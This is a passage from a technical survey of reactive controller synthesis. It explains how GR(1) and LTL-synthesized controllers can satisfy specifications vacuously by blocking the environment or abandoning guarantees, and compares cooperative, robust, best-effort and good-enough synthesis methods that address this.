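The GR(1) algorithm works on a game graph whose positions record, for the maze, where the robot and the obstacle are and whose turn it is. Take the simplest case, with one assumption and one guarantee of the "infinitely often" kind. Let Jᵉ be the set of positions that the environment must visit infinitely often, and Jˢ the set that the controller must then visit infinitely often. Pre(S) is the set of positions from which the controller can make sure that the next position lies in S. The controller can win from exactly these positions:

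νZ. μY. νX. (Jˢ ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬Jᵉ ∩ Pre(X))

The symbols μ and ν are instructions for computing a set by repetition. A least fixed point, μ, starts with the empty set and adds positions until nothing changes. A greatest fixed point, ν, starts with all positions and removes those that fail the condition. The three parts of the formula are three ways for a position to be good for the controller:

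- It is in Jˢ, and the controller can stay among the winning positions Z.
- The controller can force a step to a position in Y, which an earlier round has already found to be closer to Jˢ.
- It is outside Jᵉ, and the controller can stay in the waiting zone X.

A controller needs the last option because it must often wait for the environment, as the robot does when the obstacle is in the passage. If the environment keeps its assumption, it eventually visits Jᵉ, and from there the controller can move closer to its goal. But X is a greatest fixed point, which keeps any group of positions that support one another. The computation therefore keeps loops from which Jᵉ can never be reached, along with loops that the environment may leave at any time. According to Ehlers and colleagues, it does not distinguish between waiting for a door that can open and waiting for one that the robot is blocking.

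The tool then extracts a strategy by ranking positions according to the round in which the computation found them. The controller prefers moves to positions found early, which normally lead quickly to the goal. In an example graph by Majumdar and colleagues, a position from which the controller can still reach its goal has the same rank as one from which it can only keep the environment away from Jᵉ, so the ranking does not steer the controller away from the second position.

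Ehlers and colleagues identify another cause, which biases the ranking towards blocking. Sometimes the safety assumptions leave the environment no legal move. Such a position counts as an immediate win for the controller, so the algorithm finds it in the first round, possibly before it finds the moves that lead to the real goal. The extracted strategy may then steer the play into the dead end instead of towards the goal. Strict implication permits this because it is the environment that must break a safety assumption.

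One example is a robot that patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid with a moving obstacle. The obstacle is not allowed to move towards the robot when the two are adjacent, and the specification assumes that it eventually moves away if they have been adjacent for long. When the obstacle is in a corner, the robot heads for its patrol goal only if the goal is very close. Otherwise, it may go to the corner and trap the obstacle there, so that the obstacle cannot move away as assumed.

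Changing the extraction step is an unattractive fix because the proof that the extracted strategy is correct depends on the preference for moves found early. Ehlers et al. and Majumdar et al. both change the fixed point instead, so that the unwanted moves never enter the ranking.

### Non-conflicting strategies

Majumdar and colleagues add one requirement to the usual GR(1) problem. Write L(f) for the set of infinite plays that can occur under the controller's strategy f, A for the set of plays on which the environment meets its liveness assumptions, and pfx for the set of finite beginnings of a set of plays. A strategy is non-conflicting if

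pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ A)

Every finite beginning that can occur under f must have some continuation under f on which the environment meets its liveness assumptions. Since f must still satisfy the original implication, the guarantees also hold on that continuation. The parked robot fails this condition because, once it has settled in the lower left, no continuation under its strategy brings the obstacle there. The robot that takes turns meets the condition because the obstacle can still start visiting its goals, whatever it has done so far.

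Non-conflictingness requires only that the environment can still satisfy its assumptions. Requiring the assumptions and guarantees to both hold on every run would not work, because the obstacle might stay in its corner even when nothing blocks it, and the robot cannot make it move.

No LTL formula can express this requirement, because it is not a property of single runs. Majumdar and colleagues show this with a graph in which the play can circle through three positions for ever or leave the circle to reach a position in Jᵉ. The set of all its plays is non-conflicting, because the exit is always available. If the exit is deleted, only the play that circles for ever remains. The set containing only that play violates the requirement, even though the same play belongs to the original, non-conflicting set. A single run does not show how the controller would have responded to moves that the environment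 never made. As with interesting witnesses, CTL* can express the requirement. For a single assumption it is A G E F Jᵉ, which means that from every point of every run some continuation reaches Jᵉ.

### The fourth fixed point

The new algorithm changes only the waiting option. Let Can(S) be the set of positions with at least one move into S, whichever player makes it. The formula becomes:

νZ. μY. νX. μW. (Jˢ ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬Jᵉ ∩ Can(W) ∩ Pre(W ∪ (X ∖ Jᵉ)))

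A waiting position now has to meet two conditions. The controller must be able to ensure that the play either stays in the waiting zone or moves into W, and at least one move into W must exist. W is computed as a least fixed point, starting from the empty set. The first positions to enter it are those that reach the controller's goal or make guaranteed progress towards it. Next come waiting positions with a move to one of these, and so on. A loop of waiting positions with no way out never enters W, because each position would need another in the loop to enter first.

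The rank of a position now has two parts. One counts the rounds of Y, as before, and the other counts the rounds of W, which measure the distance to an exit from the waiting zone. The strategy always chooses a move that lowers the rank. In the maze, the robot may therefore pass through the lower left cell but not settle there while it has a move that leads towards an exit. The environment can repeatedly send the play back to a position further from the exit. But if the play visits Jᵉ infinitely often, the controller eventually reaches its goal.

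The inner fixed point keeps open a path to the controller's goal, but not necessarily to the environment's. This is enough if every play that visits Jˢ infinitely often also visits Jᵉ infinitely often. The maze does not meet that condition, since the robot could travel back and forth between its goals for ever while the obstacle stayed in the upper right. To check the condition, the algorithm deletes the positions in Jᵉ and searches the remaining graph for a play that visits Jˢ infinitely often. If it finds one, it adds the assumption to the list of guarantees. This does not change the original implication, because "A implies G" and "A implies both A and G" are equivalent, but it requires the controller to help the environment reach its goals.

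Ehlers and colleagues had reached a similar result four years earlier with a different construction. They remove every controller move that would leave the environment without a legal reply, and add two tests to the usual formula. The first requires that from each waiting position, some path leads to the controller's goal or closer to it. The second requires that from each winning position, some path leads to every one of the environment's goals without leaving the winning region. The resulting controller works through its own goals in turn and then through the environment's. If no move brings the play closer to the current environment goal, the controller goes on to the next goal in the cycle, because the environment has had its chance to reach that one. If the environment can trap itself whatever the controller does, no fully cooperative controller exists. In that case, they suggest running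 an ordinary controller and switching to a cooperative one if the play reaches a position that allows it.

### What the extra requirement costs

A fixed point with d alternations between μ and ν takes on the order of n^⌈d/2⌉ rounds, where n is the number of positions. This is n² for both three and four alternations, so adding the fourth does not change the asymptotic number of steps in the usual symbolic algorithm, which handles whole sets of positions at once. That algorithm needs O(n² · k · m) steps, where k is the number of guarantees and m the number of assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues say their method is theoretically worse than the classical one for algorithms that treat positions one at a time.

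They measured the practical cost by enlarging the maze in two ways. Adding rows also added goals, and adding columns lengthened the walk to the passage. They then repeated the test with an obstacle that could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that no controller could block it. The table gives each controller's number of states and computation time.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard | Non-conflicting | Standard, unblockable obstacle | Non-conflicting, unblockable obstacle |
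|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10; under 1 s | 46; under 1 s | 35; under 1 s | 50; under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34; under 1 s | 1,401; 8 s | 1,119; 1 s | 1,513; 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64; 21 s | 5,799; 201 s | 3,926; 37 s | 6,000; 163 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94; under 1 s | 2,144; 4 s | 744; under 1 s | 2,318; 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397; under 1 s | 14,259; 32 s | 4,938; 2 s | 15,465; 54 s |

In the original maze, the standard algorithm returned a blocking controller every time. With 20 rows, the blocking controller has 64 states, while one that takes turns has 5,799. Any tool that selects for small controllers would therefore tend to return the blocking one even if both were available. When blocking is impossible, the standard controller for the same maze grows to 3,926 states, so most of the difference in size comes from performing the task instead of blocking. The non-conflicting algorithm is still slower in that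 comparison, by a factor of about four in the 20-row maze and 27 in the widest one.

Ehlers and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the 15-by-8 grid, ordinary synthesis took 0.8 seconds and cooperative synthesis 1.3. On a random 32-by-32 maze with a door, the times were about 28 and 464 seconds, and memory use rose from 205 to 590 megabytes. These increases are tolerable for a computation that an engineer runs once before deployment. However, both sets of measurements come almost entirely from robots in grids. Majumdar and colleagues' only other benchmarks were three specifications without liveness conditions, on which the two algorithms returned the same controllers.

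The requirement also has a limit that faster computation cannot remove. A non-conflicting controller leaves the environment at least one way to keep its assumptions, but the environment may be unable to use it. Suppose the obstacle has gone up through the passage and the robot is waiting in the lower middle cell for the obstacle to reach the upper right. If the obstacle first has to return to the lower left to recharge its battery, the robot blocks its way, and each waits for the other. The specification does not include the battery, so it does not require the robot to make room. Majumdar and colleagues describe this limit as an implicit assumption that the environment is "maximally flexible".

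### Comparing a controller with its alternatives

In the earlier *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010) define unfair blocking by asking whether another correct controller, or the environment without any controller, could have done better after the same history.

A best-effort controller may make the assumptions impossible to keep only if, after the same history, every other correct controller would have done so too. In one example, the controller starts with a choice between two actions. After the first, the assumption and the goals can both hold forever. After the second, the goals would fail if the environment kept the assumption, so a correct controller has to stop the environment from keeping it. A controller that always takes the second action is not best-effort, because a better action was available at the start. But a controller that leaves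 both actions open is best-effort, even though it may take the second, because no correct controller could do better from that point and the definition doesn't take into account that the controller could have avoided reaching it.

An assumption-preserving controller meets a stricter standard. It must never make the assumptions impossible to keep if the environment, left to itself, could still have kept them without breaking the safety goals. In the example, only a controller that avoids the bad action meets this standard. Both standards require the environment only to keep its assumptions when it can.

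D'Ippolito and colleagues also show how easily an engineer can create the problem. Their main example is a factory in which a robot arm carries products between an oven, a drill and a press. The specification assumes that raw products keep arriving. To keep the model finite, they let each finished product return to the start as a new raw one. Products therefore arrive only if the arm finishes the earlier ones, so an arm that does nothing stops the supply and satisfies the specification. They suggest assuming instead that whenever the arm puts a product in the out tray, the environment eventually puts one in the in tray. The environment can satisfy this assumption whatever the arm does. They prove that if an environment can satisfy its assumptions from every state regardless of the controller, every correct controller is assumption-preserving.

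### Levels of cooperation

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer extend the idea to full LTL and replace the single test with a scale. For the assumptions, the guarantees and their combinations, they ask whether the controller enforces the property on every run or only keeps it possible at every point. Combining these conditions gives 128 descriptions, but many are equivalent, leaving 14 distinct levels besides the trivial one. Six include ordinary correctness.

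In one example, an IT provider has a customer whose computer has broken. The provider promises either to deliver a new computer or to get the old one working again and supply free printing materials. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way eventually clears, and that a technician who can get through eventually fixes the machine. The provider itself can also block the road.

| What the provider does | What this achieves |
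|---|---|
| Blocks the road and does nothing else | The implication holds, and nothing more |
| Blocks the road but keeps sending printing materials | The guarantee can still come true, if the computer recovers by itself |
| Leaves the road open, sends a technician and materials | The assumptions can still hold, and the guarantee holds if they do |
| Blocks the road but delivers new computers | The guarantee always holds, but the assumptions cannot |
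| Leaves the road open and delivers new computers | The guarantee always holds, and the assumptions still can |

A controller at the remaining level would enforce both the assumptions and the guarantee, which is impossible here because the provider cannot clear other people's blockades. Non-conflicting synthesis corresponds to the provider who sends a technician along an open road. The scale does not rank this provider, who helps others and depends on them, against the one who blocks the road but delivers new computers. The second provider keeps the promise unconditionally but harms everyone else. The engineer has to decide which is better for the application.

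The synthesis method finds the highest level that the controller can enforce, and the controller moves up during operation if the environment's behaviour makes a higher level possible. For instance, a controller may need the environment to perform a difficult sequence of actions once, which the environment might get wrong. After the environment has performed the sequence, the controller can avoid requiring it again and leave the environment able to keep its assumptions from then on. The worst-case complexity remains doubly exponential, like that of ordinary LTL synthesis. Ehlers and colleagues considered this too high for robots, so they developed the GR(1) version for one level of the scale.

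### Asking more of the environment

Other approaches make stronger demands on the environment or make the controller's task harder. Obliging games do the latter. As Majumdar and colleagues describe them, they also require that the environment can always still reach its goals, but the controller must meet its guarantees even when the environment does not reach those goals. Such games are harder to win, and no controller could win one in the maze, because no robot can get past an obstacle that stays in the passage.

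Assume-admissible synthesis assumes that the environment plays an admissible strategy, which is one that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every opponent that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. The method solves one synthesis problem for each side, and if both have solutions, the controller wins against every environment that plays admissibly. Majumdar and colleagues consider admissibility a stronger assumption than their own, which is only that the environment reaches its liveness goals if nothing prevents it.

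Rational synthesis also proposes strategies for the environment's components. It assumes that the components know one another's goals and will follow the proposed strategies as long as these are optimal for them. One version requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium, in which no component can do better by changing only its own strategy. Bloem and colleagues point out that an equilibrium may still leave a component's goal unmet if that component has no better strategy. A controller that reaches its own goals but prevents another component from reaching its goal can therefore still qualify as a solution.

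Assume-guarantee synthesis constructs both components so that together they satisfy both specifications, and each still works if the other is replaced with any version that meets its own specification. Suppose that component 1 must raise a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row, and component 2 must repeat each signal one step later. If component 1 signals every third step, component 2 could repeat the signals by counting steps, but it would fail with a different component 1. A version that reads each signal and copies it works with all of them. Now suppose that component 2 must also never stay silent for two steps in a row. This is possible only if component 1 signals every second step, which its specification does not require. The two components could be built to work this way together, but assume-guarantee synthesis has no solution, because a replacement for component 1 might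 signal less often.

A GR(1) specification is not well-separated if it lets the system prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents a way to synthesize controllers that do not do this even when the specification allows it, without redesigning the environment. The paper also offers fast heuristics for detecting such specifications.

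Nayak's doctoral thesis, *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), presents an algorithm that computes assumptions, so that an engineer does not have to guess them. These assumptions capture all the cooperative behaviour by other components that would let a controller satisfy its specification. For systems with several components, a negotiation procedure refines the assumptions step by step into contracts, and each component then gets a controller that respects its contract. Nayak applies the method to robots that work alongside people. The robots cooperate with a person whenever possible and request cooperation only when they need it. The person must be able to understand a request and be willing to act on it, which is more than non-conflicting synthesis requires, but a robot facing a blocked passage can then ask for help instead of waiting.

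## Controllers that stop trying after an assumption fails

An environment can also break an assumption without the controller causing it. For example, a specification may assume that two clients never request a resource at the same moment, but they may do so because one of them has a fault or because the engineer misjudged them. If the assumption is a safety property, nothing later in the run can undo the violation, so the implication from assumptions to guarantees is true and whatever the controller does afterwards counts as correct.

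A broken liveness assumption does not release the controller at any particular moment, since no finite part of a run can violate it.

Bloem and colleagues show the effect of a broken safety assumption with an arbiter that must answer every request in the same step:

- Assumption: G(¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂)
- Guarantee: G((r₁ → g₁) ∧ (r₂ → g₂) ∧ (¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂))

If both clients send requests at once, the guarantee requires two grants but forbids them to coincide, so no controller can meet it at that step. The arbiter could serve requests as before from the next step on, but an arbiter that ignores every later request is equally correct and may be smaller. The strict implication used by GR(1) tools does not rule this out, because it requires safety guarantees to hold only until the environment breaks a safety assumption.

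Another example is a flight control system that must meet its timing constraints as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. When a 101st plane arrives, the controller may stop serving planes altogether, because the synthesis algorithm treats the specification as satisfied once the assumption fails. Ignoring the extra plane or serving all of them a little more slowly would be far better. The available resources may even be enough to handle some groups of 101 planes with no loss of service.

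### Laziness and giving up

Bloem and colleagues distinguish lazy controllers, which neglect guarantees they could still enforce, from controllers that give up, which neglect guarantees they cannot enforce but might still meet with luck. The arbiter is lazy after the simultaneous requests.

The formula GF(o ∧ X i), where o is an output and i an input, illustrates giving up. It requires the controller to turn o on one step before the environment turns i on, infinitely often. No controller can enforce this, since the environment may never turn i on. A standard tool therefore reports that the specification is unrealizable, and if a play reaches a position during operation from which the controller cannot enforce its goal, the game solver's choice of move is arbitrary. Yet a controller that always keeps o on satisfies the formula whenever the environment turns i on infinitely often, while one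 that keeps o off forever is certain to violate it.

The flight controller can show this fault too. It might handle many more than 100 planes if they do not all signal an emergency at once. A controller that gives up treats that unlikely worst case as certain.

### Tolerating a limited number of violations

The simplest way to prevent a controller from abandoning its guarantees after an assumption fails is to delete the assumption and synthesize again. This rarely works, because engineers usually add an assumption only when the guarantees are unachievable without it. Topcu and colleagues instead weaken the safety assumptions of a GR(1) specification in very small steps for as long as the guarantees remain achievable. The resulting controller keeps all its guarantees under some environment behaviour that the original assumptions excluded.

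A k-resilient controller keeps its guarantees if the environment violates safety assumptions at most k times between periods of good behaviour, provided those periods are long enough for the controller to recover. For example, if a robot's specification assumes that an obstacle never moves more than one cell at a time, the robot might keep an extra cell's distance in normal operation so that one longer move by the obstacle doesn't cause a collision. Sometimes tolerating violations of one assumption makes it impossible to tolerate violations of another. The method by Ehlers and Topcu then presents every combination of tolerance levels in which no level can be raised without lowering another.

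A less demanding alternative is to add recovery transitions to a finished controller. A tool adds them for inputs that the assumptions exclude, if some response would still let the controller satisfy all its guarantees once the assumptions hold again. The controller's normal behaviour stays the same, so the robot would not keep the extra distance, and a jump might leave it with no safe response.

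All these methods enlarge the set of environment behaviours under which the guarantees hold in full. Outside that set, they place no new constraints on the controller. For the two-request arbiter, simultaneous requests always fall outside the set, because no controller can answer both correctly.

### Limiting the damage

Robust synthesis allows some guarantees to fail but aims to keep the failures in proportion to the violations that caused them. It uses one measure of how badly the environment has broken its assumptions and another of how badly the controller has broken its guarantees, and searches for a controller with the best worst-case ratio between them. In k-robustness, as Georgescu and colleagues describe it, the total cost of the controller's errors must stay below k times the total cost of the environment's errors.

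For safety properties, a natural measure is the number of steps at which a violation occurs. Suppose the two clients collide once and then take turns forever. An arbiter that drops one of the colliding requests and carries on commits one violation in response to the environment's one. An arbiter that stops serving commits a violation at every later request, so the ratio of its violations to the environment's is unbounded, and robust synthesis rejects it.

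The choice of measure also affects what happens during the collision itself:

| Response to the simultaneous pair | Steps with a violation | Individual guarantees violated |
|---|---|---|
| Grant one request | 1 | 1 |
| Grant neither | 1 | 2 |
| Grant both | 1 | 1 |

Counting steps does not distinguish between the three responses. Bloem and colleagues also mention counting individual guarantees, which makes granting neither request look worst but still ranks a double grant as no worse than a dropped request. On a real bus the double grant could corrupt data, so the engineer would have to weight mutual exclusion more heavily.

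Liveness violations cannot be counted this way, because however long a client waits for an eventual grant, there is no step at which the violation occurs. Some methods therefore assume that the liveness assumptions always hold and require that if the environment breaks safety assumptions only finitely often, the controller breaks safety guarantees only finitely often. The controller cannot determine whether the latest violation was the last, so it has to recover after each one. A stricter version also requires the controller to meet its liveness guarantees even if the safety violations never end.

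Bloem and colleagues object that these methods optimise only for the worst case. If a hostile environment could force ten failures for each violation of an assumption, a controller that always fails ten times per violation has the best possible ratio, even in an environment where it could have avoided nine of those failures.

### Comparing controllers that can all lose

Worst-case analysis does not distinguish between controllers for GF(o ∧ X i), because each of them loses against some environment. Assume-admissible synthesis applies dominance to the environment, but dominance can also rank controllers, because it compares them one environment at a time. One controller dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other does and at least one more. A controller is admissible if no other controller dominates it.

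The table compares three controllers for GF(o ∧ X i), with steps numbered from 0:

| Environment | o always on | o always off | o on at even steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| i at every step | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| i at even steps only | succeeds | fails | fails |
| No i until o has been off once, then i at every step | fails | fails | succeeds |

In the second row, the controller in the last column always turns o on one step too early or too late. The always-off controller fails against every environment, so the other two controllers dominate it. Neither of them dominates the other, because each succeeds where the other fails, and both are admissible. A controller that turns o on once every thousand steps is also admissible. Bloem and colleagues suggest turning o on as often as possible, but dominance does not express that preference, because it excludes a controller only if another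 one succeeds against all the same environments and at least one more.

Faella studied several criteria for rational behaviour in positions where the controller cannot force a win, and concluded that admissibility may be a good choice. He also gave an efficient way to compute admissible strategies for a class of goals that includes the parity condition. Tools can reduce any LTL specification to this condition. The resulting controller plays a winning strategy wherever one exists, and elsewhere plays a strategy that would succeed if the environment cooperated.

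Damm and Finkbeiner look for a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as every alternative. Such a strategy may not exist, but for a single controller an algorithm can find one or prove that there is none in doubly exponential time, the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis. If a winning strategy exists, every dominant strategy is also winning. They are mainly interested in systems of several processes. For specifications known to have dominant strategies, they can synthesize such systems even where the classical distributed synthesis problem is undecidable.

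### Best-effort synthesis

In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) combine dominance with assumptions. They consider only environment strategies that enforce the assumption E, meaning that E holds whatever the controller does. A controller's strategy is best-effort for its goal φ if no other strategy dominates it against these environments.

An equivalent definition looks at each finite history that can arise under the strategy. The history has one of three values:

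- Winning (+1): the controller can still enforce φ against every environment that enforces E.
- Pending (0): it cannot enforce φ, but some such environment would let it succeed.
- Losing (−1): φ will fail whatever either side does, as long as the environment enforces E.

A strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the highest possible value after every history. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes the resulting behaviour. The controller enforces the goal if it can, and otherwise acts so that it will succeed if the environment cooperates. If the environment's cooperation makes the goal enforceable, the controller enforces it from then on. If the goal has become impossible, the controller may take any legal action.

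A best-effort strategy always exists, and if the goal is enforceable, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. Aminof and colleagues prove that finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTL synthesis. An earlier decidability proof had implied only a quadruply exponential bound.

The algorithm builds deterministic automata for ¬E, E → φ and E ∧ φ and runs them side by side as a single graph. It first solves the ordinary game for E → φ, which yields a winning region and a strategy for it. It then finds the positions from which the environment can still enforce E and removes the environment's moves that could take the play outside them. In the remaining graph, it looks for a strategy that achieves E ∧ φ if both sides cooperate. The final controller uses the first strategy inside the winning region and the cooperative one everywhere else.

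Aminof and colleagues use a *Star Wars* example to show that looking for a best-effort strategy for the implication E → φ can give very bad results, although it may seem simpler. The captured droid C-3PO has to load boxes onto a ship and can lift at most 30 kilograms per step. His captors will dismantle him if he stops while boxes are waiting, or if the ship has to leave before he has finished. If he sees Luke Skywalker, he will be rescued two steps later. These rules are the assumption E, and the goal φ is to avoid being dismantled before the rescue. He cannot enforce φ, because he controls neither the ship's departure nor Luke's arrival.

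Compare two strategies for the first step, when 40 kilograms of boxes are waiting:

| Strategy | Under the rules | Against one environment that breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Load boxes | Survives if the ship stays long enough and Luke comes | The ship leaves at once and the captors dismantle him |
| Load nothing | The captors always dismantle him | The captors do nothing |

If C-3PO idles, the environment in the last column violates E, so E → φ is true. If he loads boxes, the environment satisfies E on that run but φ fails, so the implication is false. So no strategy that loads boxes can dominate every strategy that does not, and some best-effort strategies for E → φ begin by doing nothing. These strategies succeed only when the environment violates E. Best-effort synthesis under E considers only environments that enforce E, which excludes this one, so C-3PO keeps loading.

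The method is also practical at least in planning, where the goal often concerns a finite run and can be written in LTLf, the version of LTL for such runs. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports only a small overhead compared with computing winning strategies, so a planner can return a best-effort strategy instead of reporting failure.

### Good-enough synthesis

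Almagor and Kupferman (2020), in *Good-Enough Synthesis*, judge a controller by input sequences instead of environment strategies. An input sequence is hopeful if at least one output sequence satisfies the specification when paired with it. A controller is good enough if it satisfies the specification on every hopeful input sequence.

For GF(o ∧ X i), the hopeful sequences are those in which i occurs infinitely often. The controller that keeps o on satisfies the formula on all of them, so it is good enough. The one that turns o on only at even steps is not, because it fails when i occurs only at even steps. Good-enough synthesis therefore distinguishes the two controllers, which dominance over environment strategies does not, because it fixes the inputs in advance and so rules out environments whose inputs depend on whether o goes off.

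The stricter requirement may be impossible to meet. For example, G(o ↔ X i) requires each output to predict the next input. Every input sequence is hopeful because some output sequence matches it, but no controller can predict every input sequence correctly. Best-effort strategies always exist, but every strategy for this formula is best-effort, so requiring a best-effort strategy rules none out.

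For LTL, a good-enough controller for φ is the same as a winning controller for (∃O φ) → φ, where ∃O φ means that some choice of outputs would satisfy φ with the given inputs. *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) proves that this reduction fails on finite runs. According to *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025), translating the formula into a deterministic automaton dominates the complexity, as it does in ordinary synthesis. If the specification is already a deterministic parity automaton, deciding whether a good-enough controller exists takes polynomial time for any fixed number of priorities, and polynomial space in general.

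Neither best-effort nor good-enough synthesis fixes the lazy arbiter. Once both clients have made requests at the same time, the arbiter's guarantee has failed and no output can repair it, so the history is losing and the input sequence is not hopeful. Any later behaviour is then both best-effort and good enough. Keeping the assumption in the specification does not help, because best-effort synthesis places no requirements on the controller after the environment has broken the assumption. The arbiter needs robust synthesis, which still distinguishes between one violated guarantee and a thousand. Good-enough synthesis can help with the flight controller, however. If the engineer drops the limit on planes and a good-enough controller exists, that controller must serve 101 planes on time whenever some schedule could have done so.

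### Environments that are not out to win

Some methods keep a controller working towards its goal by assuming that the environment is too simple to block it every time. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) describes a robot that must use one of three charging stations for two steps in a row without colliding with a person. Ordinary synthesis finds no controller, because the person could always move into the robot's lane. But a person modelled as a three-state machine can block at most two stations, since blocking all three takes four states.

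The controller acts on one hypothesis about the person's machine until the person does something inconsistent with it, then moves to the next. This works if testing a hypothesis can never leave the robot unable to succeed. Deciding whether a game has this property is co-NP-complete. In games without it, the controller may have to work out which tests are safe, and Raju and colleagues prove that the general problem is at least PSPACE-hard.

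*Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2019) considers only input sequences that consist of a beginning and a part that repeats forever, with a total length of k. In one example, an arbiter may withdraw a grant from a client that is still requesting only if that client will never stop. No arbiter can determine this in general, but with the bound, k consecutive steps of requests are enough to establish it. If the specification is still unrealizable, the goal becomes a controller that satisfies it on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the bounded inputs.

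A controller can also hand control to a person. In a method by Li and colleagues for systems such as autopilots and driving assistance, a tool computes how the environment could force the controller to violate its specification. During operation, the controller checks whether the real environment is behaving that way and, if so, alerts the operator some steps before a failure becomes possible. Otherwise it keeps running, even though it could not guarantee its specification in the worst case.

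### Rewriting the specification after a violation

The methods so far decide in advance how a controller should respond to broken assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues start from an observed violation and change the specification to account for it. Given a realizable GR(1) specification and a finite trace that violates its assumptions, they look for a new specification that meets four conditions:

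- The new assumptions allow the observed trace.
- They are weaker than the old ones.
- The new guarantees are no stronger than the old ones.
- The new specification is realizable.

Replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" meets all four conditions. Any controller then satisfies the specification, including one that does nothing, so realizability alone is a poor test of a repair.

A less extreme version occurs in earlier work by Buckworth and colleagues. Their arbiter has an input a that shows whether the bus is open. The specification assumes G a, and one guarantee forbids grants while the bus is locked. After the environment locks the bus, their repair replaces both this assumption and the guarantee with "true", so the new arbiter ignores a and may grant access to a locked bus. Weakening the assumption to GF a, which requires only that the bus always eventually reopens, would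 have preserved every guarantee.

Georgescu and colleagues rank repairs by preferring stronger guarantees when the assumptions are equal, and stronger assumptions when the guarantees are equal. Most work on robustness prefers the weakest assumptions, so that the controller works in as many environments as possible. They argue that an engineer can learn little from one observed trace about what else the environment might do. If the engineer relaxes an assumption too far in the wrong direction, the next violation may require a further relaxation under which the guarantees can no longer be met.

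Their algorithm weakens formulas instead of deleting them. It can add a condition to the left side of an implication, add an alternative to the right side, or turn "now" into "eventually". It first weakens the violated assumptions. If none of the resulting specifications is realizable, it computes how the environment can defeat the controller, extracts finite example plays, and weakens the guarantees until they allow those plays. It repeats this until every branch of the search ends in a realizable specification, then filters and merges the results.

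They compared the algorithm with a baseline that deletes the violated assumptions and as few guarantees as possible. In all five case studies (an arbiter, a lift, a mine pump and two traffic systems), the algorithm found a single specification that ranked above everything the baseline produced. However, they devised the ranking themselves, and an algorithm that weakens formulas has an obvious advantage over one that deletes them. They did not test whether engineers would prefer the resulting controllers.

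The mine pump controller must pump when the water is high and must not pump when there is methane, and its specification assumes that the two never occur together. When they do, the baseline drops one of the two guarantees and produces a pump that is always on or always off. Georgescu and colleagues list the guarantees of their final repair as equivalent to the originals. But those guarantees contradict each other whenever high water and methane coincide, so a correct controller can encounter that situation only on runs where the environment has also broken the new assumptions. The controller is then free to do anything in the situation that prompted the repair. Earlier in the paper, they discuss a weaker rule, to pump when the water is high and there is no methane, which would have kept the pump off in this case.

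Their ranking also considers only logical strength, so it does not penalise assumptions that the controller can break. For the arbiter, they mention G((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a) as another repair that keeps every guarantee. If a client makes a request and the bus then stays locked for ever, the arbiter can win under plain implication only by granting access to the locked bus, which violates a guarantee but breaks the assumption in the same step.

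The algorithm also has to search many candidate specifications. It examined 4,571 to find one for the mine pump and 831 for the arbiter. Georgescu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is too slow to repair a running controller, so engineers would have to anticipate likely violations and prepare the adapted specifications beforehand.

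## Late responses, endless postponement and actions that take time

A controller can satisfy all its guarantees, in an environment that satisfies all its assumptions, and still be useless because it responds too late. The response formula G(r → F g), for example, sets no limit on the wait. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2007), in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for some unspecified k, and often cannot accept a controller without such a bound.

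### How long a finite controller can wait

A finite-state controller that satisfies the plain response formula G(r → F g) always has a bounded response time. If a Mealy machine with n states satisfies the formula in every environment and a request arrives at step t, the machine grants at one of the n steps t, t + 1, …, t + n − 1.

To see why, suppose the machine grants at none of the steps from t to t + n − 1. Counting the states at both ends, it passes through n + 1 states during these steps. It has only n different states, so at least one occurs twice. Between the two occurrences, the machine read some sequence of inputs and never granted. If the environment sends that sequence again, the machine starts from the same state, so it gives the same outputs and returns to that state. If the environment repeats the sequence forever, the request never gets a grant, and the machine violates the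 formula.

A machine can delay each grant for as long as the bound allows by counting n − 1 steps after the request. Only a controller with unlimited memory could delay grants without any bound, for example by making each request wait one step longer than the last.

This bound depends on the machine that the tool builds. The designer does not choose it, because n does not appear in the specification. Tools that minimise the number of states keep the bound low as a side effect, and the two-state arbiters from the first section never make a client wait more than one step. Minimising gates does not guarantee a low bound, since a circuit with only 20 bits of memory can have more than a million states.

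### Two ways to lose the bound

The argument fails when the controller depends on the environment to make progress. The earlier arbiter, whose bus may be locked, has the assumption GF a that the bus opens infinitely often. A sensible two-state controller remembers whether a request is pending and grants it as soon as it can, but its client still waits a thousand steps if the bus stays locked that long. If a is false throughout the stretch of inputs to be repeated, repeating that stretch forever violates the assumption, so the controller still satisfies its specification.

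The delay is still bounded if it is counted in openings of the bus instead of steps. An n-state controller must grant a request by the nth opening after it. Suppose the controller let n openings pass without granting. Among its states at those openings and just after the last one, some state would occur twice, and the inputs between the two occurrences would include an open bus. The environment could repeat those inputs forever without breaking its assumption, so the controller would violate its guarantee. The controller may still let n − 1 openings go by, and the environment is not responsible for that part of the delay.

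The bound can also disappear without any assumption, if the thing that must eventually happen is itself a statement about the rest of the run. The following is a slightly simplified version of an example by Kupferman and colleagues, with one input i and one output o:

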